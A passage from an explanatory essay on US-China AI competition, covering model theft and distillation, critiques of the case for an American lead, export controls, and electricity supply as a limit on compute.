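If a Chinese spy copied the files of an American model, China could catch up to that model in a day, but it would still need chips to run it. With a twelfth of the compute, Chinese users could run about a twelfth as many copies, and Chinese labs could do correspondingly less automated research with it. Theft therefore threatens the US lead in model capability more than its lead in using models. It would do the most damage once a stolen model could help design the next one.

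Copying from outside is slower but more common. Anthropic warns that Chinese labs distill American models and also use them as tools for their own AI research. A lab that can rent the leader's best model also gets part of the leader's research speed-up. American companies can reduce this by keeping their strongest models for internal use, though they would lose sales. Anthropic adds that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls might limit it too.

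Other critics question what the lead is for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

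Amodei's plan to slow down partly addresses that last point, since its purpose is to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't address the first. So far, the clearest practical advantage from a few months' lead has been in finding security flaws, which helped defenders as well as potential attackers. There is no comparable evidence for a lasting lead in manufacturing or military power.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in research at home. Someone who expects a decisive change by 2028 could accept all of this and still want strict controls, because a delay of a few years would be enough.

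### Electricity

Electricity could become the main limit on AI in the United States, as chips already are in China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and China as ahead in energy. The analyst firm Futurum Group calls the United States "the country with a power problem".

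Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centers will have a capacity of about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, with a little under 70% in the United States and 15% in China. The US share would be around 250 gigawatts, or about half the country's current average electricity use. China's share would be about 55 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of its current use. If American utilities can't supply that much power, American compute will grow more slowly than chip production allows, and the gap with China will close sooner.

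Europe 2031 puts China's current share of world AI compute at 11.5% when measured by power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, so China's chips use about 2.3 times as much power as the world average for the same amount of computation. Plentiful electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce.

A power shortage would also raise the cost of refusing Chinese buyers. If American customers lacked the electricity to run more chips, Nvidia would find it harder to sell them the ones China can't buy.

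American companies could build or rent data centers abroad instead. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though some may never open. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues more broadly that the West can match China's scale only if allies pool their demand and production. Tighter controls can hinder this. The November rule's licence requirement for Brazil, for example, may make it harder for local companies to build data centers that American developers could use.
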